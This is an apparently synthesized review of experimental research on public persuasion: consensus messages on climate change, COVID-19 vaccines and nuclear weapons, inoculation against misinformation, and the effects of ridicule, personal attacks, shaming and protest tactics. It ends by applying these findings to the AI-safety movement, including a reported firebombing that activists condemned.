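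Coppock admits that different groups never change their views by exactly equal amounts, and that a big enough experiment will always find some difference. He claims more firmly that information hardly ever moves one group toward a position and another away from it. His book covers 23 survey experiments, on subjects such as gun control, the minimum wage and free trade, and none of them produced a backfire. Porter and Wood tested more than fifty corrections of false claims and found none either. Other researchers have reported cases, so Coppock says only that backfire is far from the norm.

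He suspects that earlier researchers confused disliking a message with rejecting it. People do rate arguments against their own side as worse, and researchers can easily assume that those arguments had no effect or backfired.

Party cues are a large exception to the rule. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), a written discussion of the book, the political scientists Eunji Kim and John Sides asked how often people meet an argument without also learning which party is behind it. Sides shared polling trends showing that Democrats and Republicans have moved apart on many issues, though both have become more accepting of gay rights and legal marijuana. He wondered whether survey experiments, which force people to read things, justify much optimism.

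Another participant, Andrew Little, saw no contradiction, because the parties may diverge just by seeing different information. Suppose a message raises support for a policy by 5 points among everyone who sees it. If it reaches 60% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans, support rises by 3 points among Democrats and 1 among Republicans. The gap grows by 2 points even though nobody resisted the message. An experiment that showed the message to everyone would correctly find that it doesn't polarize the people who see it, but would miss the polarization caused by the campaign's uneven reach.

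Diana Mutz pointed out that if two groups always move in parallel, the gap between them never closes. Even a very successful consensus campaign might therefore leave the partisan gap unchanged, in which case Kahan's observation that the gap hasn't closed would not be evidence of a backfire.

### When someone answers back

Survey participants usually read a message without the reply it would get in public debate. Van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2017) included a reply in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*. They first asked 1,000 Americans to rate six common arguments against climate science. Participants found the claim that scientists disagree the most familiar and convincing. In a second study, the researchers showed some of the 2,167 participants a real petition whose organizers claim that over 31,000 American scientists have signed a statement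 denying the evidence for catastrophic warming.

Some people read the 97% message and then the petition. Others also read a warning between the two. The short warning said that politically motivated groups mislead the public about how much scientists disagree. The long warning added facts about this petition, including that fewer than 1% of the signatories had a background in climate science and that Charles Darwin and members of the Spice Girls were among the names.

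This method is called inoculation, by analogy with a vaccine. People see a weakened form of a misleading argument along with its refutation, so that they can resist the full version later. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, in participants' estimates of scientific agreement.

| What people read | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing on climate | +0.4 | +0.7 | +1.9 |
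| 97% message | +19.7 | +15.8 | +23.0 |
| Petition | −9.0 | −9.1 | −9.0 |
| 97% message, then petition | −0.5 | +0.6 | −8.0 |
| 97% message, short warning, petition | +6.5 | +4.5 | +6.9 |
| 97% message, long warning, petition | +12.7 | +11.1 | +10.8 |

The petition eliminated the effect of the 97% message. The short warning preserved a third of the effect, and the long warning preserved almost two-thirds. Among people who saw the message without the petition, Republicans raised their estimates even more than Democrats did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Republicans hear the message only as an insult.

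The results for people who saw both the 97% message and the petition give Kahan more support. Compared with people who saw only the petition, Democrats who read the 97% message first gave estimates of scientific agreement about 10 points higher, but Republicans' estimates were only 1 point higher. Van der Linden and colleagues correctly point out that the message didn't lower Republicans' estimates. But if the difference is real, a consensus message in a contested debate widens the gap between the parties by raising only one party's estimates. The 9-point difference could be chance, since each group had only about 65 Republicans and the margin of error on the difference is roughly 11 points. It deserves a proper test because debates are normally contested.

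The warnings have limits as a remedy. The long one worked against a petition its writers had already seen, while a campaign usually has to guess what its opponents will say. Participants also read everything in one sitting, with the petition last, which may have made both the damage and the protection look more clear-cut than they would be outside the study. The warnings mainly protected people's estimates of scientific agreement. The treatments had no notable effect on people's own beliefs about climate change, though the 97% message on its own slightly raised support for public action. Like the warning about fake debates in Voelkel's megastudy, these warnings were also partly adversarial, though they named no party. A warning that named one might not work as evenly across parties.

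A newer study suggests that counter-messages can have wider effects than consensus messages do. In *New evidence for the Gateway (mis)Belief Model*, Dolan (2025) describes how Logemann, Rode, Maertens and van der Linden reanalyzed two earlier American experiments. In the smaller one, all 207 people read a consensus message, and some then read misinformation about scientific agreement. The misinformation lowered their estimates of agreement and, to a lesser extent, their belief that climate change is happening, but it didn't significantly change every belief.

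In the larger experiment, 755 people read either the misinformation or a neutral text. Those who read the misinformation gave lower estimates of scientific agreement and were less convinced that humans cause climate change, less concerned about it and less willing to support action against it. Consensus messages seldom have as much effect in the opposite direction.

A ceiling effect could account for much of that imbalance. The participants were mostly liberal and well educated, so they had little room to become more convinced and plenty to become less so. In a skeptical population, agreement might have a stronger effect than doubt. The researchers also tested only one kind of misinformation, and their samples weren't nationally representative.

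Skeptical opinion pieces can do similar damage. *Study: Belief in Climate Change Drops Amid Skeptical Content*, in GW Today, describes an experiment by Porter, Nyhan and Wood in which people read real-world styles of coverage, including science articles and skeptical opinion pieces. The science articles made people's beliefs more accurate, but Porter called the gains "fleeting", and skeptical articles nearly eliminated them. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to doubt the scientific consensus after reading the skeptical pieces.

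### After ten days

Persuasion also fades without opposition. Across the experiments in which Coppock questioned people again, about a third to a half of the original effect remained after ten days. In the only study where he followed people for 30 days, the effect had shrunk by day 10 but didn't shrink further.

If the effects of consensus messages fade at the same rate, their average effect on people's own beliefs would fall from 0.12 to between 0.04 and 0.06. For an opinion that half the public holds, a 5-point gain would shrink to about 2 points. That rate comes from studies of other subjects, and few studies have followed up on climate messages directly. Goldwert's team detected no effect after two weeks, but most of its participants had dropped out by then. But the effects of a message about Czech doctors' trust in COVID-19 vaccines lasted for months.

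A message can keep the parties further apart even as its average effect fades. Rand Paul's article on the flat tax, for example, pushed the parties in the online sample about 0.6 points further apart. Ten days later, 80% of the effect remained among Republicans and 58% among Democrats, so the average effect had shrunk, but the extra gap between the parties was still about 0.6 points. With 860 people this could easily be luck, and readers could tell Paul's party from his name. But few researchers check whether the gap fades along with the average effect, and the gap matters more to anyone worried about polarization.

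Repeating a message might strengthen a fading effect, but it probably won't add a new gain each time. Većkalov and colleagues found that the 97% message corrected estimates less among people who already knew it.

### How much of Kahan's objection remains

Conservatives who read a consensus message usually move slightly toward the scientists, even if some of them resent it, contrary to the prediction that they would turn against climate science. Kahan's doubts about what such messages achieve have held up much better. The effect is a tenth of a standard deviation, it halves within ten days, and the next skeptical article can cancel it, so one would expect it to leave little trace in a decade of polls.

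His claim about polarization is also broader than the experiments can test. He thinks years of public argument over who accepts the science teach people which answer belongs to which camp, and a single message in a survey can't reproduce that. Climate change had split the parties before most of these experiments began, so many people in the control groups had already learned which answer went with their side. Finding no backfire from one more message is therefore weak evidence about the effect of all the earlier ones.

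Kahan supports his account by pointing to risks that don't divide Americans by party, such as those from raw milk and medical x-rays. Few Americans could explain the science of either. He argues that they learn what to believe by watching sensible people on their own side act on scientific advice, rather than from messages about how many scientists agree.

His best example is southeast Florida, where four politically mixed counties adopted a joint climate plan with 110 actions. Republicans and Democrats there disagreed about the causes of global warming as sharply as other Americans did, but they overwhelmingly agreed that local officials should deal with rising seas and protect drinking water from storm surges. Public meetings had dealt with visible, practical problems, and residents didn't have to say which side they were on.

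The example shows that people can cooperate on a risk without first agreeing about the science, but it doesn't show that the meetings caused the cooperation. Kahan's research team advised the counties, and there was no similar region without meetings to compare them with. Florida also had an unusually strong reason to act, because flood defenses protect the people who pay for them. Cutting emissions mostly benefits people elsewhere. The plan included some cuts, but Kahan concedes that their effect on the global climate would be negligible.

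## Has expert agreement moved opinion on vaccines and nuclear issues?

Most Americans had taken a side on climate change long before researchers ran experiments on their views. By contrast, nearly all Czech adults who were unvaccinated against COVID-19 in March 2021 would have to decide within a few months whether to get a dose. Only about 9% of adults had received one, and most of the others couldn't get one yet. *Communicating doctors’ consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations* (Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues, 2022) used those months to test whether a consensus message can change what people do as well as what they think.

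### What Czech doctors thought

The team first had to find out whether doctors agreed. Every doctor in the country must join the Czech Medical Chamber, which sent a short survey to the 70% of members it could reach electronically. Of the 9,650 who answered, 89% trusted the approved vaccines, 2% didn't and the rest were unsure, while about 95% planned to recommend vaccination to their patients. Only about a quarter of those contacted replied, so doctors who favored the vaccines might have been overrepresented. But 88% of Czech doctors later took the vaccine, although they didn't have to.

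The public thought doctors were far more divided. In a broadly representative sample of 2,101 adults, the average guess was that 61% of doctors trusted the vaccines, and the most common answer was 50%. Bartoš and his colleagues suspect that journalists helped create this impression by pairing each expert who favored the vaccines with one who had doubts.

Half of the sample then saw three charts of the doctors' answers, each with a short written summary. The other half saw nothing about the survey. The researchers questioned the same people 11 more times, until the end of November.

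| When | Outcome | Effect of the charts |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks later | Estimated share of doctors who trust the vaccines | +5 points |
| Two weeks later | Share who intend to take a vaccine | +3 points |
| July to November | Share who have had at least one dose | +3.5 to +4.4 points |
| September and November | Share who intend to have a booster | about +4 points |

The range for vaccination comes from two ways of adjusting the data. The lower figure uses only the adjustments the researchers had committed to in advance. The higher figure also adjusts for chance differences between the groups, because the people who saw the charts started out slightly less vaccinated and slightly less aware of doctors' views. Both figures have a margin of error of about 3 points, so the true effect could be less than 1 point or as much as 7. If it was about 4, roughly one in seven people who would otherwise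 have gone unvaccinated got a vaccine because of the charts.

People who have just read that doctors approve of a vaccine might falsely claim to have had it. To check, the researchers had a different survey company ask the same people whether they had been vaccinated. Only two people who had reported a vaccination in the main survey denied it in the other survey, one from each group.

### Why the effect lasted

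By Furukawa and Leucht's formula, a gain of 4 percentage points on a vaccination rate of about 72% is an effect size of roughly 0.12, the same as the average effect of consensus messages on personal belief in the meta-analysis by van Stekelenburg and colleagues. The charts' effect was therefore ordinary in size, but it stands out because it was a change in behavior and was still there eight months later. The persuasive effects Coppock measured typically shrank by half or more within ten days.

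Part of the explanation is that nobody can undo a vaccination, so someone who took a dose in June still counted as vaccinated in November, even if they had forgotten the charts. But many participants had to wait weeks or months for their turn. The difference between the groups appeared only as they became able to get the vaccine, so some effect of the message must have lasted through the wait.

People probably didn't remember the exact number. The true figure was 28 points above their average guess, but two weeks after they saw it, their estimates had risen only 5 points more than the control group's. Vaccination rose by almost as much as the estimates, whereas in the 27-country climate test belief rose only a fifth as much as perceived consensus. Perhaps people forgot "89%" but remembered that doctors were happy with the vaccine. They may also have asked their own doctor, who would most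 likely have told them the same thing. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Bartoš and colleagues expect such messages to work better where people trust doctors more and underestimate their agreement more. The Czech Republic ranks near the middle of 29 countries for trust in doctors, so the result doesn't depend on exceptional trust. But even average trust in doctors is a considerable advantage, because most people have relied on advice from a doctor they've met. Czech participants also underestimated agreement by more than participants in the 27-country climate test, whose guesses were only about 12 points too low.

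The message also left people with one clear thing to do. A Czech who concluded that the vaccine was safe could book a free appointment and would personally get most of the benefit, whereas someone who accepts climate science still has to decide which policy to support. The charts also included no shaming of people who refused the vaccine and no appeals from party leaders, tactics that other vaccine campaigns have used.

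### The same idea in Spain and Poland

Elsewhere, consensus messages on vaccines have often had less effect. Lyons, Mérola and colleagues (2023), in *When experts matter*, tested several versions on a national sample of 5,087 Spaniards, and none changed beliefs about vaccines. But messages about genetically modified food raised both perceived consensus and people's own belief that the food is safe, and lowered support for banning it. These effects were modest, and stating a higher level of agreement didn't consistently increase them.

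The size of the misperception may explain the difference. Spälti, Lyons and colleagues used the same Spanish sample in *Partisanship and anti-elite worldviews as correlates of science and health beliefs* and found that false beliefs about GM food were especially common. The messages therefore had more to correct. They also worked on people prone to conspiracy theories, who held more of these false beliefs.

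The drop in support for a ban is notable because the climate messages had so little effect on policy views. Safety is the main argument for banning GM food, so someone who decides it is safe has little reason to want a ban.

The Polish results are harder to reconcile with the Czech ones. In *Strong correlational but no causal evidence*, Czarnek and Kossowska (2024) told people that 97% of medical scientists consider COVID-19 vaccines safe. A week later, estimates of scientific agreement were still 6 or 7 points higher than in the control group, a difference at least as large as the change in the Czech study. But the message had no consistent effect on worry about the vaccines, belief that they work or support for vaccination policies. A second experiment found no effect on intentions to take a vaccine either. Neither political ideology nor adding an acknowledgment that the public was divided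 changed the results.

Timing may account for much of this. People saw the Czech charts before they had to choose whether to be vaccinated. The Polish experiments took place in December 2021 and June 2022, when anyone who wanted a vaccine had been able to get one for months. About 48% of the population was unvaccinated in the first period and 43% in the second. Those who hadn't taken the vaccine by then had mostly decided not to, and they averaged about 1.6 on a five-point scale of willingness to have a first dose.

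The Polish message was also less convincing. Participants found its claim about vaccines less credible than the control group found a similar claim about brushing teeth. The Czech charts came from a named professional body that had just surveyed nearly 10,000 doctors.

The two countries' results may also conflict less than they seem. In the half of the second Polish experiment that asked for opinions only after the message, each group had about 270 people, which gives a margin of error of about 0.17 standard deviations, so an effect as large as the Czech one could easily go undetected. Two other experiments were more encouraging. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* reports that an American message reduced belief in the discredited link between vaccines and autism, though in a small, unrepresentative sample. Białek, Meyers and colleagues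 (2023) found in *COVID-19 vaccine skeptics are persuaded by pro-vaccine expert consensus messaging* that messages about expert agreement could persuade even skeptics.

An authority can also withdraw a consensus message. Until November 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stated on its website that vaccines don't cause autism. Under pressure from the Trump administration, it replaced this with a statement that science can't rule out a link. Researchers then randomly assigned 2,989 Americans to read the old version, the new one or neither, according to the University of Vienna's *Communication from the US health authority CDC fuels scepticism about vaccines and science*. Those who read the new version expected more side effects, were less willing to get vaccinated and trusted the CDC less.

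### A majority of scientists on nuclear power

Nuclear power is a useful comparison because the partisan split is different. In a 2022 Gallup poll, 60% of Republicans favored it, compared with 39% of Democrats. Many scientists also support it, so a message about their support would conflict with the views of more Democrats than Republicans.

In an American online experiment, 901 Democrats and 733 Republicans each guessed what share of one group (scientists, their own party or the other party) supported expanding nuclear power, then read the actual figure and guessed again. Some versions said "atomic" instead of "nuclear", in case "nuclear" reminded people of bombs. Everyone then rated nuclear power on scales such as unsafe to safe and dirty to clean.

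People who read the figure for scientists, 65%, raised their estimates by about 9 points more than those who read about a party. The increase was about 1 point smaller for each step to the right on a seven-point ideology scale. Conservatives may trust scientists less, but they also like nuclear power more, so they may have started with higher estimates.

The effect on attitudes is much less clear. In a mediation analysis, larger upward revisions to estimates of scientists' support were associated with less favorable views of nuclear power and less trust in scientists. The researchers suggest that people may feel bad when they learn how wrong they were. But the people who raised their estimates most must have started with low ones, and someone who thinks few scientists support nuclear power probably already dislikes it. Participants rated nuclear power only once, after the message, so we can't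 tell whether the message backfired or they already held that opinion. There was also no untreated comparison group, because everyone read some percentage.

The results for party messages have a similar problem. The researchers expected people to accept a figure about their own party readily, but these messages lowered estimates of support, which the researchers describe as resembling a backfire. Yet a Democrat who guesses that 50% of Democrats favor nuclear power, and then accepts a message saying that about 40% do, would also lower their estimate.

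Calling the technology "atomic" didn't improve opinions of it and slightly lowered trust in scientists. The experiment mainly confirms, on another subject, that people revise their estimates of what scientists think. It also tested a weak form of consensus, since a reader can reasonably conclude from 65% support that scientists disagree.

### Describing the catastrophe instead

All these messages tell people how many experts hold a view, but a warning about nuclear war can instead describe its effects. In *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (2023), Ingram tested a warning about nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight for years and cause worldwide famine. He works at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research group on threats that could end civilization.

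In January 2023, he recruited 1,500 people in Britain and 1,500 in the United States. Half of each sample answered questions about nuclear winter and then looked at two graphics for a minute. The graphics drew on a 2022 study estimating that a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could starve five billion people. Everyone then read invented news reports in which Russia explodes three nuclear weapons over Ukraine and kills at least 15,000 people, and said how they wanted their government to respond. The table shows the share who supported a nuclear strike on Russia.

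| | Without graphics | With graphics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, everyone | 20.9% | 18.0% | −2.9 points |
| Conservative voters | 33.3% | 22.3% | −11.0 points |
| United States, everyone | 21.1% | 17.5% | −3.6 points |
| Democratic voters | 24.6% | 15.8% | −8.8 points |
| All other Americans | 17.2% | 19.6% | +2.4 points |

CSER's *Public awareness of ‘nuclear winter’ is too low given current risks* (2023) describes the American result as a 16% fall, which is a relative change rather than a fall of 16 percentage points. Ingram calls his results statistically significant, but a simple comparison of the percentages gives a margin of error of about 4 points for each country, larger than the overall difference in either. Combining the two countries gives a fall of 3.3 points with a margin of 2.8, so the graphics probably reduced support for retaliation, though perhaps only slightly.

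The last row of the table, which subtracts Democrats from the American total, shows that the whole fall in support in the United States came from Democrats. Support among other Americans rose slightly, well within chance. Democrats were more willing than other Americans to retaliate before seeing the graphics and less willing afterward. Perhaps they paid more attention because a president they had voted for would have to make the decision. The difference may also be a fluke, since there are many ways to divide a sample. Still, a warning about a shared catastrophe doesn't necessarily move both parties together. The gloomy climate message in the 63-country tournament also put off skeptics.

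Despite these doubts, the graphics seem to have changed a policy preference, which a count of experts rarely does. The fall of 3.3 points is an effect size of about 0.12, compared with only 0.02 for the 97% message's effect on support for climate action in the 27-country test. The comparison is rough, because choosing a response in an imaginary war is very different from supporting climate policy. A plausible reason for the difference is that readers of the 97% message have to work out what scientific agreement implies for policy, while the graphics described a possible result of the decision participants were about to make.

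The graphics changed some participants' answers even though participants also learned that scientists still dispute how severe a nuclear winter would be. For a risk on which experts are divided, that is more encouraging than anything in the research on consensus messages.

It is less clear which part of the treatment worked. The people who saw the graphics had also just estimated how many people would die from blast, radiation and starvation, but the control group hadn't. The graphics also covered direct deaths as well as famine. Everyone answered within minutes, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would last until a real crisis.

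Two American survey experiments from 2018 had similar results. According to World BEYOND War's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support for Their Use*, vivid information about what the weapons do to a city made people less likely to support a nuclear strike, as did an explicit risk of retaliation. World BEYOND War campaigns against war, but the finding is consistent with Ingram's.

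### What people remember from the 1980s

The best-known attempt to show the public a nuclear catastrophe is *The Day After*, a 1983 American television film about a nuclear attack on the Midwest. Ingram's survey suggests that the debates of that period stayed in people's minds. In the United States, 9.1% of respondents said they knew a lot about nuclear winter from the debates of the 1980s, compared with 7.5% from recent media and 5.2% from recent research. In Britain the figures were 5.4%, 3.2% and 1.6%. The 1980s debates ranked first in both countries even though many respondents were too young to remember them.

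The survey didn't ask about the film, though, and people can remember a danger without changing their minds about policy. *The Day After* also aired during mass protests against nuclear weapons and the first public discussion of nuclear winter, so its effect would have been hard to isolate by comparing polls taken just before and after the broadcast.

Ingram also sees strong evidence that the prospect of nuclear winter influenced Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev when they discussed disarmament in 1985 and 1986. If he is right, a warning can affect policy by persuading a few leaders, regardless of its effect on average opinion.

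### When officials argue against a ban

Campaigns about catastrophic risks usually demand something that governments may oppose. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans possessing them. The US government has tried to discredit the treaty ever since. *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, 2022) tested the government's arguments against the treaty on 1,219 Americans.

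Roughly 65% of the control group, which heard no criticism of the treaty, favored joining it. Three other groups read an official argument against it, and a fifth read a group cue, which applied social pressure by citing other people's opposition. Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, reran the analysis on the same data, confirmed the main results and added separate figures for women and men. The table shows the percentage-point change in support.

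| What people read | Everyone | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treaty is hard to enforce and verify | −19.1 | −21.9 | −17.1 |
| The US needs nuclear weapons for protection | −17.0 | −27.6 | −7.5 |
| The treaty undermines an older nuclear treaty | −8.4 | −20.0 | +2.9 |
| Group cue | −10.4 | −17.6 | −4.2 |

The most effective argument had an effect size of about 0.5, four times that of Ingram's graphics, and reduced support from a clear majority to less than half. The margin of error for the whole sample is about 9 points either way, so the ranking of the arguments is uncertain, and the small rise among men who read about the older treaty is probably noise. But the two strongest effects are far too large to be due to chance. Women started out more supportive than men, at 72% against 58%, and most of the arguments moved them more than they moved men.

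Opinion shifted against the treaty among both Democrats and Republicans. Democrats responded most to the claim that the treaty is hard to enforce, and Republicans to the claim that the country needs its weapons.

The messages had little effect on how strongly respondents opposed nuclear weapons themselves. People can want to eliminate nuclear weapons and still conclude that this treaty won't work. This pattern is roughly the reverse of the one for climate messages. It also means that widespread fear of a catastrophe protects a specific proposal less than its supporters might hope.

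The experiment favored the critics by leaving their arguments unanswered. Many Americans had probably heard little about the treaty beforehand, so one paragraph of criticism could make up a large share of what they knew about it.

An experiment in Japan offers a check on that explanation. Baron, Gibbons and Herzog (2020), in *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, gave 1,333 Japanese respondents the same kinds of argument, including a warning that the treaty might weaken American nuclear protection of Japan. To apply social pressure, they used an invented statistic that 74% of people with similar answers opposed the treaty. Support for joining the treaty was 75% in the control group and between 72% and 75% in the other groups.

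The Japanese experiment had about 265 people in each group, so it could have missed a drop of a few points, but not one of 17 or 19. The Japanese public commemorates Hiroshima and Nagasaki every August and has debated nuclear weapons for decades. Only 7% of the control group were undecided, which is low for a Japanese survey. Such settled opinions are hard to shift, as Polish opinion on vaccines was by the end of 2021.

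American opinion may also have hardened since the experiment. The data are from August 2019, before Russia invaded Ukraine and began making repeated nuclear threats. In *Gender Analysis and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, their 2023 reply to Daarstad and colleagues, Herzog and colleagues wonder whether the same arguments would have the same effect today.

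## What do ridicule and attack do to those who hear them?

The American officials who argued against the nuclear ban treaty criticized the treaty, not its supporters. Public arguments often get more personal. If an investor calls a researcher who warns about AI a cultist, the insult may affect the researcher, the investor's own supporters and undecided listeners differently. The effect may also depend on whether the target is ordinary people who disagree, a rival advocate or a company.

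### Jokes at someone's expense

Ridicule can change its target's behavior. Janes and Olson, in *Is It You or Is It Me?*, describe a 1981 experiment in a university course. Some students got a handout with cartoons mocking those who skipped the reading, some got one that insulted them without humor, and others got a gentle reminder. The students who got the cartoons did best on a surprise quiz. Janes and Olson suggest that people hesitate to hit back at a joke for fear of looking like a bad sport. But these students presumably already accepted that they should do the reading, so a joke could make them feel guilty for skipping it. Someone who thinks AI risk is nonsense wouldn't feel guilty about ignoring it.

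Mockery may also change the people who do it. In another experiment that Janes and Olson review, participants who recited disparaging jokes about Newfoundlanders then expressed more negative stereotypes of them than participants who recited other jokes. People who only listened to jokes about men or lawyers thought no worse of either group. These results are only loosely comparable, because lawyers have more status to protect them than Newfoundlanders do. People also find jokes funnier when they dislike the group being mocked, so a joke about AI executives can spread widely among people who already disliked them.

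Janes and Olson's own experiments tested onlookers. In the first, participants watched eight minutes of stand-up comedy in which the comedian told harsh jokes about another man, the same jokes about himself, or jokes about nobody in particular. Participants then rated cartoons on a sheet that already showed made-up scores from "previous participants", with the highest scores given to the least funny cartoons. People who had watched the comedian mock someone else gave ratings closer to the false scores than the other two groups did. They also played a ring-toss game more defensively, standing very close to the peg or so far away that they had an excuse for missing. A second experiment, with an instructional video about changing a bicycle tire, had similar results. Janes and Olson call the effect "jeer pressure".

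If ridicule has the same effect in politics, it makes onlookers go along with whatever most people seem to think. Mockery would then discourage people from voicing an unpopular view but might have little effect on a popular one. Onlookers could also stay just as worried about AI but stop mentioning it. This is a guess, because rating a cartoon doesn't put friendships at risk the way a political opinion can.

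In a third experiment, a professor on video taught viewers to write haiku. They found him warmer and respected him more when he made fun of himself than when he told no jokes. Making fun of someone else did not improve their opinion of him.

Satire often contains an argument as well as a joke. In 2014 the comedian John Oliver staged a television debate on climate change between three doubters and 97 scientists. Brewer and McKnight (2017), in *A Statistically Representative Climate Change Debate*, found that watching it made people more certain that global warming is happening and more inclined to think that scientists agree. Because the sketch also conveyed the scientific consensus, we can't tell how much the mockery added.

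### Rude comments about a new technology

*The "Nasty Effect"* (Anderson, Brossard and colleagues, 2014) tested how insults between strangers in the comments below an online article affect people who read them without joining in. The researchers chose nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the smallest scales, as the topic because most Americans knew little about it and were still forming an opinion.

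In one study, 2,338 Americans (UW-Madison, 2013) read the same balanced blog post about the risks of nanotechnology, followed by comments. The comments expressed the same reactions in every version, but politely in some and rudely in others. Scientific American's *More on rudeness, civility, and the care and feeding of online conversations* (2013) gives the results for people who were already wary of nanotechnology.

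| View of nanotechnology's risks | After polite comments | After rude comments |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43% | 32% |
| High | 46% | 52% |

Rude comments turned an almost even split into a 20-point lead for the view that the risks are high. Across the whole sample, the comments pushed opinions apart according to how religious people were and how much they already supported the technology. Anderson and colleagues suggest that people who find a discussion hostile rely on their existing values instead of the information in front of them. The rudeness was mild by internet standards; Brossard told WFDD's *Nasty Effect* that the comments were "quite tame" and used words like "idiot".

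The effect may not be reliable. *Gibt es den "Nasty Effect"?*, a 2020 replication at the University of Zurich, found no effect for nanotechnology. It did find one for nuclear power, which depended on participants' prior views of the technology. The replication had only 162 participants split between the two technologies, so it could easily have missed a real effect or produced a false one.

The original study is still a useful warning for both sides of the AI debate. The insults added no facts about nanotechnology and didn't help either side in particular, but they moved people in different directions depending on where they started, which is polarization with little persuasion. However, the groups that moved apart weren't political parties, and AI is much more familiar now than nanotechnology was then.

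### Attacking an expert's ability or motives

An attack can also target the person who makes a claim. *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (Barnes, Johnston and colleagues, 2018) compared several such attacks with ordinary scientific criticism in two experiments, one with 439 American students and one with 199 adults. Participants read short scientific claims, for example that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. An added sentence then criticized the study, criticized the scientist, or accused the scientist of faking the data. Participants rated each claim on a six-point scale. The table shows how much each criticism reduced their support for the claim, as an effect size (d).

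| Criticism | Students | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a flaw, such as no control group | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| The scientist fabricated data in this study | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| The scientist fabricated data in an earlier study | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| The scientist has a financial conflict of interest | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| The scientist's degree is from a university with low standards | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Other researchers consider the scientist sloppy | 0.11 | 0.08 |

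A payment from the company that makes the foot powder did about as much damage as a serious flaw in the research, even though the payment doesn't make the claim false. The two attacks on the scientist's ability had no clear effect, so readers seem to forgive a mediocre scientist more easily than one who may have a reason to mislead them.

The effective attacks were several times stronger than the average effect of a consensus message on people's beliefs, which is about 0.12. This comparison makes attacks look stronger than they would usually be, because Barnes and colleagues invented the claims or chose obscure ones so that nobody would have a firm opinion, and nobody defended the scientist. An insult aimed at a well-known person on a well-known subject should matter less.

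The effect of an attack also depends on who makes it. In another experiment, *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, participants rated a scientist whom someone else had contradicted. They trusted the scientist slightly more if the critic had a vested interest (6.3) than if the critic had none (6.1). The critic's expertise made a bigger difference, with ratings of 6.5 if it was unrelated to the claim and 5.8 if it was relevant. But only people with greater scientific literacy considered the critic's interests and expertise. An AI investor who attacks safety researchers may therefore do less damage than a disinterested computer scientist would, but mainly among scientifically literate people.

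### Shaming people who disagree

Campaigns sometimes blame ordinary people instead of experts. During the COVID-19 pandemic, some vaccine campaigns told people not to be selfish. Unvaccinated people interviewed for *Navigating the uncertainty* said this made them feel shamed and morally cut off from everyone else. Pressure from family and friends usually worked better. One woman said a daughter gave in after hearing that both parents worked in constant contact with the public. That appeal was also about other people's safety, but it came from someone the daughter knew and gave her a concrete reason.

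Rosenfeld and Tomiyama (2022), in *Jab my arm, not my morality*, surveyed 846 unvaccinated American adults. Those who felt more strongly that vaccinated people were judging them as immoral were also more firmly opposed to getting the vaccine, even after the researchers accounted for other factors. Shaming may have hardened their opposition, but firm refusers may also get into more arguments about vaccines or be quicker to see a judgment where none exists. The researchers didn't randomly assign people to be shamed, so the survey can't show whether the opposition or the feeling of being judged came first.

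Giovanni Travaglino, a social psychologist who studied shame and compliance with pandemic rules, told Time in *How to Convince People to Get Vaccinated* that the idea that shaming makes people obey is "absolutely wrong". He probably overstates the case, since the student cartoons are a small counterexample. Shame may work on people who accept a rule but have been careless about it, and fail on people who reject the rule.

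A campaign can also gain compliance while making people like each other less. Asia Research News' *The price of persuasion* describes a study in eight countries in which arguments for vaccination increased both willingness to comply and hostility toward people with opposing views, known as affective polarization. The researchers suggest that penalties, though controversial, might cause less resentment than moral blame because they address complaints about fairness.

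Attacking the other side's leaders has a different drawback. A post on the website of Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, says that anti-vaccine organizers deserve ridicule but that denouncing them gives them the attention they want. It also says vaccine advocates exaggerate a small fringe's influence. This is an opinion rather than an experimental result, but the risk of giving opponents attention is plausible for any group most people have never heard of.

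### Protest and violence

Protests are a form of attack that the public watches from outside. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments about movements such as animal rights and opposition to abortion. Participants supported a movement less when its members did something extreme, such as blocking a highway or vandalizing property, mainly because they identified less with the protesters. In five of the six experiments, they also became less supportive of the cause itself. Tactics that win attention and put pressure on institutions can also reduce public support.

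A movement may still benefit from its extremists. In *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions*, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) told participants about movements with a radical and a moderate faction. Participants supported the moderates more if the radicals used extreme tactics, because the moderates then looked more reasonable. Radical demands alone didn't have this effect. The two sets of results are compatible if extreme tactics reduce support for the faction that uses them but increase support for moderate factions, which requires people to see the factions as separate groups.

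The public may not be able to do this with groups that warn about AI. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI safety, says the usual response to the movement outside Silicon Valley and Washington is "Who are you guys?" In March 2026, a protest in San Francisco against the race to build more powerful AI drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. With a crowd that small, most people have nothing to compare a radical with.

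In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about the risk of human extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on a public forum run by PauseAI, an activist group. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. According to Transformer, people who work on AI also quickly condemned it, but many people outside the field made admiring jokes on Reddit and Instagram, some under their full names.

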